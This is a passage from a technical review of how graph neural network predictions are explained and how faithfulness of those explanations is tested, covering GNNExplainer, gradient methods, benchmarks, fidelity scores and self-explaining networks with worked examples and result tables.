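With the same trained weights, attention went from worse than GNNExplainer to better in every column. Much of its poor results in 2019 may therefore have come from the averaging. But part of the gain on BA-Shapes may come from distance alone, because weighting by path favours edges close to the target, and the edges of a house are close to any node in it. Shin and colleagues noticed that their method strongly emphasised the nearest edges even within the house.

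Shin and colleagues also tested faithfulness on seven real datasets. They set one edge's attention score to 0 before the softmax and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. For the original layer, this drop had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88 with the path-weighted scores, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for averaged attention. For GATv2, the correlation with the path-weighted scores was only 0.03 to 0.27. They conclude that attention makes graph networks highly explainable, but these figures support that only for the original layer. The test is also lenient on attention, since it changes the attention scores themselves and leaves the edge in place. Setting a score to 0 does not make the edge's weight 0, and an edge whose score was negative gets more weight than before.

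## What does GNNExplainer leave out, and do other graph explainers do better?

In the example of a node with four neighbours, GNNExplainer gave nearly the same mask value to an edge that counted against the prediction and an edge that made no difference. According to He and colleagues, this happens because of the way gradient descent trains the mask. Their analysis also implies that the mask reveals little about how much each edge contributed.

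### The mask follows the sign of the edge gradient

An edge gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when the weight on an edge changes slightly. In a network with one linear layer and no size penalty, the best mask keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively, because each one raises the logit regardless of which others are kept. The proof assumes two classes, messages that the network sums, and no bias terms.

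In a deeper network, an edge's effect can vary with its mask value $m$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial m} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial m}$$

where $z$ is the logit of the predicted class and $p$ its probability. Since $1-p$ is always positive, gradient descent raises $m$ when the edge gradient is positive and lowers it when the edge gradient is negative. That is why the best value is 1 or 0 for an edge whose gradient never changes sign. The size of the gradient affects only how quickly $m$ gets there. An edge that adds 2 to the logit and one that adds 0.1 can both end up near 1, if the penalty is small and training runs long enough.

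To see how well this describes real masks, He and colleagues compared them with a simple baseline that scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. The average similarity was 0.85 for a four-layer network on a version of the Infection data. The similarity was 0.96 for one prediction by a two-layer network on Cora, a collection of research papers linked by citations.

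He and colleagues suggest that the usual penalties can keep the mask close to the baseline even in predictions about whole graphs, where almost all edge gradients do change sign. Their theorem applies to one edge at a time, so it does not cover edges that help only in combination.

### Recovering the evidence against a prediction

He and colleagues demonstrated the loss of negative evidence on a graph of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and it got every node right. Suppose a node has three red neighbours, one blue and two grey, and the network adds 1 for each red neighbour and subtracts 1 for each blue one. Ideally, the scores would be:

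| | Each red neighbour | Blue neighbour | Each grey neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer for "more red" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer for "more blue" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference between the two masks | 1 | −1 | 0 |

As in the four-neighbour example, the irrelevant edges reach 0 only because of the size penalty. In the experiment, GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the simple baseline, which here counted only gradients above 0.001.

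As the table also shows, running GNNExplainer for the opposite class picks out the evidence against the original prediction, and subtracting this second mask from the first restores the signs. The difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the edge gradients. But a single backward pass gives those gradients directly, so the subtraction mainly helps people who already use GNNExplainer and want to know what it left out.

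The remedy works less well with more than two classes, because no class is the opposite of the predicted one. When He and colleagues added green nodes, the edges to nodes of other colours no longer had negative gradients, because the network could learn the evidence for each colour separately.

### Training one explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, from 2020, instead trains one small neural network on many predictions. This network takes a representation of an edge, built from the hidden states of the nodes at its ends, and outputs the edge's mask value. After training, it can explain a new graph in a single pass. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes PGExplainer as a way to explain all instances at once.

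According to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both look for masks that maximise mutual information with the original prediction. PGExplainer should therefore leave out negative evidence too. It may also do badly on graphs unlike those it was trained on, a risk GNNExplainer avoids because it learns a new mask for each prediction.

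### Searching for a subgraph

SubgraphX does not train a mask. It searches among connected subgraphs and scores each candidate with a Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the candidate subgraph $S$ and the individual nodes around it. If $P$ is the set of players and $f(T)$ is the network's output when only the players in $T$ are present, the score is

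$$\phi(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq P \setminus \{S\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|P|-|T|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(T \cup \{S\}) - f(T)\big)$$

This is the change in the output when $S$ joins, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. Suppose the logit for "mutagenic" is 4 if a molecule has both a nitro group and a carbon ring, and 0 otherwise. The nitro group adds 0 if it arrives first and 4 if the ring is already there, so with the ring as the only other player, its score is 2. Scoring the nitro group by removing it from the whole molecule would give 4, and scoring it by keeping only the nitro group would give 0.

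With 20 players there are more than $10^{18}$ orders, so in practice SubgraphX samples some of them. It also cannot try every subgraph, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which removes parts of the graph step by step and spends more time on the branches that have scored well so far. Because SubgraphX scores a group of nodes together, it can give a high score to a combination whose parts do nothing alone, but it needs a lot of computation.

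### Explanations for each layer

GNNExplainer gives each edge one mask value for all layers, although an edge may matter in only one. In the two-layer network for the nitro group, the oxygen–nitrogen bonds affected the ring carbon only in the first layer, when nitrogen received the oxygens' states, and the nitrogen–carbon bond only in the second, when nitrogen passed those states to the carbon.

GraphMask learns to decide separately for each edge in each layer whether the network can do without the message. Edge gradients can also give each edge a separate score in each layer. He and colleagues proved that for a linear network this score equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer, and the scores within each layer then add up to the logit. In the nitro example, each of the two oxygen–nitrogen bonds scores 1 in the first layer and the nitrogen–carbon bond scores 2 in the second,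 so the scores in each layer add up to the ring carbon's final value of 2.

Gradients and edge removal can give an edge different importance scores, even in a linear network, when all layers share one mask value $m$ for that edge. If information crosses the edge and comes back over it in the next layer, its contribution to the output is multiplied by $m$ twice, so it is proportional to $m^2$. At $m = 1$ the gradient of $m^2$ is 2, but removing the edge by setting $m$ to 0 lowers $m^2$ by only 1.

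GNN-LRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to graphs, goes further by scoring each walk through the layers, such as oxygen to nitrogen to carbon. The number of walks grows very fast with their length. If every node has ten neighbours, 10,000 four-step walks end at each node.

He and colleagues proposed an algorithm that finds the top walk without listing every walk, by working backwards through the layers and recording the best continuation at each node. On Infection, it recovered 99.1 per cent of the correct paths, compared with 91.1 per cent for an earlier approximate method that took about the same time. The test was favourable because each target had a single correct path and the network made no errors on the test graph.

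### The smallest change that flips the prediction

Counterfactual explainers look for a change to the graph that would have changed the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer, for example, looks for the fewest edges whose removal changes the predicted class. For the node whose four neighbours contributed +2, +1, 0 and −1.5 to the logit, the explanation is the +2 edge alone, because removing it lowers the logit from 1.5 to −0.5 and changes the prediction. GNNExplainer with a small penalty returned the +2 and +1 edges, because both raise the logit when the rest of the graph is removed.

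Both explanations are correct. A customer whose loan application was rejected may want the counterfactual, while a chemist looking for a group of atoms that is enough to make a molecule mutagenic may prefer the other. But a counterfactual can leave out a lot of supporting evidence, as it does here with the +1 edge. It also leaves out edges that count against the prediction, since removing them would only strengthen it.

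### Networks built to be explained

B-cos graph networks take a different route. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, changed the network itself so that each prediction splits exactly into contributions from the nodes and their features. They replaced the usual weights and ReLUs with a transform whose output for an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 is

$$\|x\| \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^B \cdot \text{sign}\big(\cos(x, \hat w)\big) = \big(|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\, \hat w\big)^T x$$

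The left side shows why the weights come to resemble the inputs they respond to. With $B = 2$, an input only partly aligned with the weights produces a much weaker output than it would in an ordinary layer. The right side shows that the transform is a linear function of $x$, except that its weights depend on $x$. If every layer has this form and the network combines messages by adding them, so does the whole network, and one backward pass computes the contributions.

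For $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The two features contribute 1.8 and 3.2. This split is exact, but it doesn't predict how the output changes when a feature is removed. If the second feature becomes 0, the cosine falls to 0.6, and with $B = 2$ the output falls to 1.08. The drop is 3.92, not 3.2, because the weights change along with the input. Groß and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the decomposition, but the decomposition doesn't answer every question a user might ask.

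They tested the method on three datasets with known explanations. If the correct explanation had $k$ nodes, they took the $k$ highest-scoring nodes and divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. With four of five nodes right, for instance, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. These are the averages:

| Method | Planted motifs | Benzene rings with halogens | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
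| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| B-cos | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

B-cos explanations took about a millisecond per graph, and GNNExplainer's took about 300. The comparison is slightly uneven because GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients explained an ordinary network, while B-cos explained its own. Better agreement could mean that the B-cos network relied more on the correct nodes, and Groß and colleagues acknowledge that such scores measure plausibility.

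The new design was also somewhat less accurate on real molecules. Its F1 score, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 in predicting activity against lung cancer cells and from 0.79 to 0.73 in predicting HIV inhibition. The contributions do not cover edge attributes such as bond type. Like the methods for making attention more faithful, this design cannot explain an already trained network.

### What the benchmarks found

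In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced GraphXAI, a library that generates graphs with planted explanations and compares explainers on them. They tested eight methods, keeping the top 25 per cent of nodes, edges or features each time. SubgraphX did best on average on the artificial graphs, with explanations about 146 per cent more accurate and 65 per cent less unfaithful than those of the other methods. Plain gradients had the second-lowest unfaithfulness, and Grad-CAM the second-highest accuracy.

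Their unfaithfulness score is 0 if the network gives the same probabilities when given only the explanation, and it approaches 1 as the probabilities diverge. If the predicted class falls from 0.99 to 0.25 in a two-class problem, the score is 0.73. The average over all eight methods was 0.75 when the planted motifs were five-node houses, so the explanations typically failed to preserve the prediction. For triangles, the score was about 60 per cent lower. Explanations based on node features were even worse, and the most faithful method beat random features by only 0.001.

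*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (He and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple gradients were also a consistently strong baseline in GraphFramEx, a benchmark from 2022, and often beat more sophisticated methods. It describes the benchmark's score as a combination of two fidelity measures, one for removing the explanation and one for keeping only the explanation. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison by Longa and others, in which graph isomorphism networks (GINs) were much harder to explain than the graph convolutional networks that most studies use. A GIN adds up the neighbours' states and passes the total through a small neural network at every layer.

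In 2026, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. Their main measure, pertinence, starts by removing edges from the highest-ranked down. It then counts how often the network's output is lower than after removing the same number of edges at random. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less because ties count as failures. For features, they substituted values from a differently classified example instead of removing anything. These are the averages for predictions about nodes' classes:

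| Method | Edges | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 |

GNNExplainer ranked features well but edges hardly better than chance. Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to noise from random perturbations, and say that neither method has access to the inside of the network. That seems doubtful for GNNExplainer, which trains its mask with gradients computed through the network. The analysis by He and colleagues suggests another reason. Pertinence depends on how edges are ranked, and the ranking of helpful edges carries little information if most of them end up with similar mask values.

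The gap between the plain gradient and gradient times input probably comes from the gradient's sign. Every edge in an unweighted graph has a weight of 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing, but saliency maps in the style of Simonyan and colleagues drop the sign. They therefore rank an edge with a strongly negative gradient near the top, although removing that edge raises the output.

The study left out PGExplainer and SubgraphX, partly because it required an explicit open-source licence and scores for both edges and features. It also used no GINs. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested explainers on GINs that classify molecules, in tasks where the correct substructure is known. These are some of the AUC scores for finding the correct edges:

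| Task | Random | Plain gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Benzene ring | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Alkane and carbonyl groups | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl groups | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Indole | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Number of rings | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer on all eight tasks in the study, and plain gradients beat it on six. But a method that does well on average can still fail completely on a particular task. Gradients were worse than random on two tasks. For alkane and carbonyl groups, the top 30 per cent of edges by gradient contained none of the correct ones.

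Luo and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own explainer, NICE, which had the highest AUC on every task, at 0.76 to 0.87. NICE addresses a weakness of masks, which can change a prediction by making signals unusually weak, whatever information those signals carry. A mask value of 0.5 halves a message in every layer, so a signal that crosses only masked edges may have an eighth of its strength after three layers. NICE instead mixes each message with random noise of the same length, which keeps the average squared length unchanged.

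### Why the rankings disagree

Gradient times input did very well in the comparison by Nerini and colleagues, but poorly in part of another study from the same year. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) used explanations to guide the training of new networks and measured whether this improved accuracy on graphs unlike the training graphs. On molecules divided into four groups by weight, guidance from gradient times input lowered accuracy for two of the groups.

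The two results do not conflict, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a network predicts mutagenicity from an irrelevant feature that is common in the training molecules. A faithful explanation marks that feature and scores well on a test that removes it. The same explanation would mislead a new network that needs to learn what causes mutations. Zhang and colleagues designed their score to detect causes in the data, so it does not measure what the original network used.

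Even for one network and one set of gradients, the ranking can depend on the test. Take the edges with contributions of +2, +1, 0 and −1.5 again, and suppose that the planted explanation consists of the +2 and −1.5 edges:

| Ranking by | Logit after removing one edge | Logit after removing two | AUC for the planted edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute gradient | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

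The signed gradient does better than the absolute gradient on removal but worse at finding the planted edges. If a benchmark reported only one of these columns, the gradient that looked better would depend on which column it was.

Technical choices also affect the scores. GraphXAI scored the top 25 per cent of the graph, while Luo and colleagues scored the top 30 per cent. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) converted GNNExplainer's edge scores into node scores by dividing each one equally between the edge's two nodes, which can blur a sharp explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the explanations for artificial graphs with planted triangles often shrank to a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so the explanation covered the whole graph and many methods scored exactly zero.

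BAGEL compared nine explainers on four kinds of test and found no clear winner. Integrated Gradients is a reasonable first choice for many graph networks. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) selected it for both GINs and graph attention networks after comparing explainers on data with known explanations. Nerini and colleagues found gradient times input nearly as good and about a hundred times faster. They recommend testing an explainer on at least 50 to 100 predictions from a user's own data, because faithfulness scores from public benchmarks may not carry over.

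## How can one tell whether a graph explanation is faithful?

Researchers test graph explanations mainly by comparing them with a planted motif or by changing the graph and running the network again. Either test can give a bad score to a faithful explanation and a good score to an unfaithful one.

### When the planted motif is not the reason

A planted motif determines the label but not necessarily the network's prediction. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) described several reasons for this. A network may need only part of the motif, may predict one class by default when it finds no evidence for another, or may be so poorly trained that it relies on something else entirely. They also noted that a trivial rule, such as marking the nearest edges, can sometimes find the motif without using the network. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*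 (2021) also lists the generation of artificial data as a common source of pitfalls.

The "house" motif has six edges, four for the square and two more for the roof. If triangles are rare in the rest of the graph, a network may not need the whole house to recognise one. Suppose it looks only for the triangle, and a perfect explainer gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and every other edge a score of 0. Against an edge outside the house, a triangle edge always wins. Each of the other three house edges ties, which counts as half a win. The AUC is

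$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

An explainer that marked the whole house would get a perfect 1, although the network ignores half of it.

Classes that a network predicts by default cause a different problem. A network might separate random graphs with a grid attached from plain random graphs by adding 4 to the logit for "grid" when it finds one and subtracting 2 in every case. A plain graph then gets −2 from the constant alone. No edge is responsible for that prediction, but an explainer that has to return ten edges will still return ten.

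Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that the average number of neighbours per node is enough to classify the graphs in BA-2Motifs, a popular dataset of random graphs with either a house or a five-node ring attached. The house has one more edge than the ring, so a 25-node graph has 26 edges with a house and 25 with a ring, which gives averages of 2.08 and 2. A network can therefore separate the classes perfectly without recognising any shape. The same rule works on two of the other three datasets they tested.

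They trained three kinds of network, all of which classified every graph correctly. One was a graph echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay random. The researchers then compared Integrated Gradients with the planted motif and with an alternative ground truth, the nodes with more than three neighbours, which push the average up. These are the AUC scores on BA-2Motifs:

| Network | Planted motif | Nodes with many neighbours |
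|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Another convolutional graph network | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Integrated Gradients looks mediocre on the echo state network when judged by the motif alone, but it may have described that network very well. The evidence for this is indirect, because Fontanesi and colleagues inferred each network's rule from the explanations themselves. The last row fits both rules, so it does little to show which one a network used. A more direct test would use graphs in which the house motif points to one class and the average number of neighbours points to the other.

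Better datasets can remove some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues designed the GraphXAI generator with these problems in mind. It labels each node by the number of motifs in its neighbourhood. If the motif is a house, however, a network could still predict the label by counting triangles, which are only part of the house. Anyone who judges explanations against a planted motif therefore needs separate evidence that the network relies on the whole motif.

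### Removing the explanation or keeping only it

Fidelity scores need no ground truth. Let $R_i$ be the explanation for graph $G_i$, and $p_y(G)$ the probability the network gives to label $y$ for graph $G$. Averaged over $N$ graphs, the two scores are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|p_y(G_i) - p_y(G_i \text{ without } R_i)\big|$$

$$\text{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|p_y(G_i) - p_y(R_i)\big|$$

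Fid₊ and Fid₋ are the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures used for text, except that they take absolute values. A good explanation therefore has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋.

The absolute values matter. Take the node whose four neighbours contribute +2, +1, 0 and −1.5 to the logit, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.82:

| Explanation | Fid₊ | Fid₋ |
|---|---|---|
| The +2 and +1 edges | 0.64 | 0.13 |
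| The −1.5 edge | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| All four edges | 0.32 | 0 |

Keeping only the +2 and +1 edges makes the network more confident, yet this explanation is penalised with a Fid₋ of 0.13. The −1.5 edge has a positive Fid₊ even though removing it strengthens the prediction. The whole neighbourhood has a perfect Fid₋, so that score means little unless the size of the explanation is reported with it. A variant of both scores counts only whether the predicted class changes, and the first explanation is ideal by that measure.

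*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) used a score that combines how necessary and how sufficient an explanation is. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, higher scores correlated strongly with closer agreement with the ground truth, such as planted motifs. The paper concludes that such a score can be used in place of the ground truth when the ground truth is unknown.

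Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion on other datasets. They scored the ground-truth explanations by one minus Fid₋, where 1 is best. The true motifs scored only about 0.5, except on a dataset of benzene rings. On BA-2Motifs, a random ranking of edges scored better than every explainer. On graphs made from handwritten digits, the highest score came from reversing the ground truth, so that the motif's edges ranked last. High fidelity may therefore indicate the planted motif on some datasets but not on others, and a user without a ground truth cannot tell which case applies.

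### Graphs the network has never seen

Amara and colleagues blame unnatural inputs, an objection that also applies to photographs with parts removed. A nitro group cut out of its molecule is a graph of three atoms, unlike the whole molecules the network was trained on. In their example, the network's internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones, and the network classified the fragments as non-toxic even though they were valid toxic fragments.

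Their remedy, GInX-Eval, adapts the ROAR test for images to graphs. After removing the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the edges, it continues training the existing network instead of training a new one from scratch, and then measures the accuracy:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy after removing the top } t$$

A high score means that the removed edges carried information the network could not replace. A companion score rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

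$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If accuracy falls by 0.3 when the first tenth of the edges are removed and then stays level, EdgeRank is 0.3. If the same fall happens only between 50 and 60 per cent of edges removed, EdgeRank is 0.15.

On an artificial dataset of houses and grids, a model without the extra training lost accuracy even when the uninformative edges were removed first. After the extra training, accuracy stayed level under this worst possible ranking and dropped sharply under the correct one.

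The results for real explainers are harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion did no better than random rankings, while GNNExplainer did about as well as the random and ground-truth rankings. Nerini and colleagues found the reverse order for edges. But on every dataset except the benzene rings, the random ranking lowered accuracy about as much as the ground truth did. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges depend on one another, so losing a few of them at random causes most of the drop in accuracy. If so, the test hardly separates a correct explanation from a random one on those datasets, and failing to beat random is weaker evidence against an explainer than it seems.

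Like ROAR, GInX-Eval tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Networks still reached 85 per cent accuracy on the mutagenicity data after half the edges were removed at random, so they had plenty left to learn from. Amara and colleagues do not propose the test for routine use, partly because it requires so much training.

Robust fidelity keeps the original network but alters the graph less. It deletes a random subset of the explanation's edges rather than all of them, repeats this many times, and averages the change in the prediction. The version for sufficiency does the same to the edges outside the explanation. With a deletion rate of 0.3, an explanation of ten edges loses three on average, so the altered graph stays closer to those the network was trained on.

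### Faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that all these scores follow one template, which is to alter part of the graph and measure how much the output changes. The scores differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change. They prove that, depending on the network and the graph, an explanation can be perfectly sufficient under one set of alterations and completely insufficient under another.

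In practice the differences can be smaller. The researchers compared explanations from three networks on graphs unlike the training data. When the alterations included replacing everything outside the explanation with material from another graph, the network CIGA scored highest, with 85 out of 100 to LECI's 83. When the alterations only deleted edges, LECI led CIGA by 88 to 86. These gaps are well within the variation between training runs, so the reversal is mild. The proof is a stronger reason to ask which alterations were used to compute a published score.

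Fidelity scores can fail to penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer network classifies a node at the end of a chain. Only the edge to its neighbour can affect the prediction. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same Fid₊ as one containing the whole chain, because deleting either disconnects the node. Robust fidelity doesn't distinguish them either, because at a deletion rate of 0.3 the relevant edge is deleted 30 per cent of the time, however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

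Azzolin and colleagues fix this by deleting a constant number of edges. If the test deletes one edge at random, it hits the relevant edge half the time in an explanation of two edges and a tenth of the time in an explanation of ten. Padding then lowers the score. They tried both scores on explanations from GSAT, a network that selects its own explanations:

| Score (higher is better) | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
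|---|---|---|
| Robust fidelity, necessity | 18 | 21 |
| Constant number of deletions | 54 | 34 |

Robust fidelity slightly preferred an explanation that covered almost the whole graph.

The same paper proves that perfectly faithful explanations of some networks are uninformative. A network is injective if different neighbourhoods always produce different hidden states, which makes it better at telling graphs apart. In such a network, any change to the computation graph, the part of the input that can affect the prediction, changes the output at least slightly. The only strictly sufficient and strictly necessary explanation is therefore the whole computation graph, or the entire input graph if the network classifies graphs. This explanation would be the same for any trained weights, so it contains no information about what the network learned. A useful explanation has to leave out parts with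 small effects, and someone has to choose the threshold below which an effect is ignored.

### Deleting an edge and silencing its message

Removing an edge can mean deleting it or silencing it, a distinction Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) draw in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* After a deletion, the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as the number of neighbours. Silencing sets the edge's message to zero and leaves the rest of the computation as it was.

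Consider a node that averages the messages from three neighbours, so that each message has a weight of 1/3. If we delete two of the edges, the remaining neighbour is the only one left and its weight rises to 1. If we silence the two edges, its weight stays at 1/3. With made-up messages of 6, 4 and 2, the node receives:

| Edges removed | After deletion | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
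| The 6 | 3 | 2 |
| The 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| The 2 | 5 | 3.33 |
| The 6 and the 4 | 2 | 0.67 |

Deleting the edge with message 2 raises the average, so the edge seems to count against a high output, but silencing it lowers the average, so it then seems to count in favour. Deleting the edge with message 4 has no effect. Serrano and Smith made a similar choice for text when they removed a sentence and scaled up the other attention weights.

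In the first layer of a network that sums its messages, the gap comes entirely from the edges that remain. If $U$ is the set of removed edges, $E$ the set of all edges, $c_{uv}$ the weight on the message from $u$ to $v$, and $\psi$ the message itself, the gap at node $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\, \psi(x_u, x_v)$$

The formula applies to the example because an average is a sum in which each weight is one divided by the number of neighbours. Only the neighbour with message 2 remains, so the gap is (1 − 1/3) × 2 = 1.33, which is the difference between the two entries in the last row.

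A GIN sums its messages with fixed weights, so the two interventions always give the same result. The results can differ for graph convolutional networks, which divide each message by a quantity that depends on the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which recomputes its attention weights.

Di Mauro and colleagues tested how much this matters on nine datasets, four artificial and five real. For each combination of dataset and network type, they trained 40 networks, ten from different random starting points at each depth from two to five layers. They then ranked the edges with two versions of Integrated Gradients, both of which put a gate between 0 and 1 on every edge. In the deletion version, the gate acts before the network counts neighbours or computes attention. In the silencing version, it scales the finished message. They removed up to half of the edges, starting from the top of each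 ranking, once by deletion and once by silencing, and measured the area under the drop in the logit. A larger area means that the output depended more on the top-ranked edges under that way of removing them, but not necessarily that the ranking is a better explanation.

The nine GINs served as a control. Deletion and silencing agreed on them to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. Of the 11 usable combinations with the other networks, 10 showed a clear dependence on the test, meaning that the advantage of one ranking over the other changed with the way of removing edges. In nine of the 11, each ranking had the larger area in the test that matched its own construction. These are some of the results for graph convolutional networks:

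| Dataset | Lead of the deletion ranking when edges are deleted | Lead of the silencing ranking when edges are silenced |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Reddit threads | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Distance between two houses | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.55 | 0.29 |

On 10 of the 11 datasets, a benchmark that only deletes edges would favour explainers built on deletion, and one that only silences edges would favour the others. BA-2Motifs was the exception in the main test, which treats each edge as two arrows and can remove one without the other. When the researchers removed both arrows together, BA-2Motifs showed the same pattern as the other datasets.

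GNNExplainer involves the same choice between deleting edges and silencing them. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, its mask silences edges because it scales the message after the network has counted the neighbours. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored the resulting rankings by both tests, the results differed clearly in 7 of the 11 combinations. The area was larger under deletion for BA-MultiShapes and under silencing for mutagenicity.

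A more basic problem is that GNNExplainer can pick different top edges each time it is run on the same network and graph. When the researchers ran it five times on each graph from different random starting masks, the rankings often correlated only weakly with one another. A separate trial with up to 1,600 steps, far more than the usual 100 to 300, did not reliably stabilize them either. Repeating the run is a simple check that needs no ground truth or fidelity score. Agreement between runs would not prove the explanation faithful, but strong disagreement is reason enough not to rely on any single run.

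The right way to remove an edge depends on the question. Deletion fits better when asking whether a prediction about Anna would change had she never met Ben, because she would then have one fewer friend. Silencing fits better when asking whether the network used Ben's message. Both can create situations that did not occur in training. Deleting a bond may leave an impossible molecule, and silencing a message creates a combination of weights and messages that no real graph would produce.

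### Networks that select their own explanation

Since it is so hard to test explanations from outside, some researchers build the explanation into the network. A self-explaining graph network has an extractor $e$, which picks a subgraph, and a classifier $g$, which predicts the label from that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The explanation is the subgraph $e(G)$. It looks faithful by construction, because the classifier is supposed to receive nothing else.

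In many designs, the classifier receives more than the explanation. The 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues lists several ways this happens. Some extractors give irrelevant edges a low score instead of zero, so weak messages still pass along them. Some classifiers start from the extractor's hidden states, which already contain information from outside the explanation. Others pool the states of all nodes at the end, including those the extractor left out.

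Closing the leaks only partly helped. On datasets where a small explanation makes sense, pooling only over the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Setting low scores to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of one network, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on a set of molecules, but it cut GSAT's accuracy on an artificial dataset from 92 to 53 per cent, probably because exact zeros make gradient-based training difficult.

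### Explanations that merely encode the label

A network without any such leak can still return a meaningless explanation, because the extractor takes the whole graph as input. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Every graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label.

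The extractor can count the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts "more blue" when it receives violet and "not more blue" when it receives green. For a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones, the explanation is the green node and the prediction is right. The network is always right, but no explanation contains a red or blue node, so a user would conclude that the green and violet nodes matter.

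The green node faithfully shows what the classifier received, but not how the whole network reached its prediction. The color's meaning is also arbitrary, since another network could return violet where this one returns green and be just as accurate if the two colors were also swapped in its classifier.

The theorem in the paper generalises the example. Suppose that every graph contains a fixed set of nodes with one node $z_y$ for each label $y$, and let $\phi(G)$ be the true label of $G$. Then the pair

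$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieves the best possible value of the training objective, averaged over all the data, for five published architectures. The proof assumes that the extractor gives each node either the highest or the lowest possible score and never returns an empty explanation. These objectives reward accurate predictions and discourage explanations with more than they need, and a single node that encodes the label does well on both counts. The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that the objective cannot rank a faithful one above it. It doesn't show how often training ends up there.

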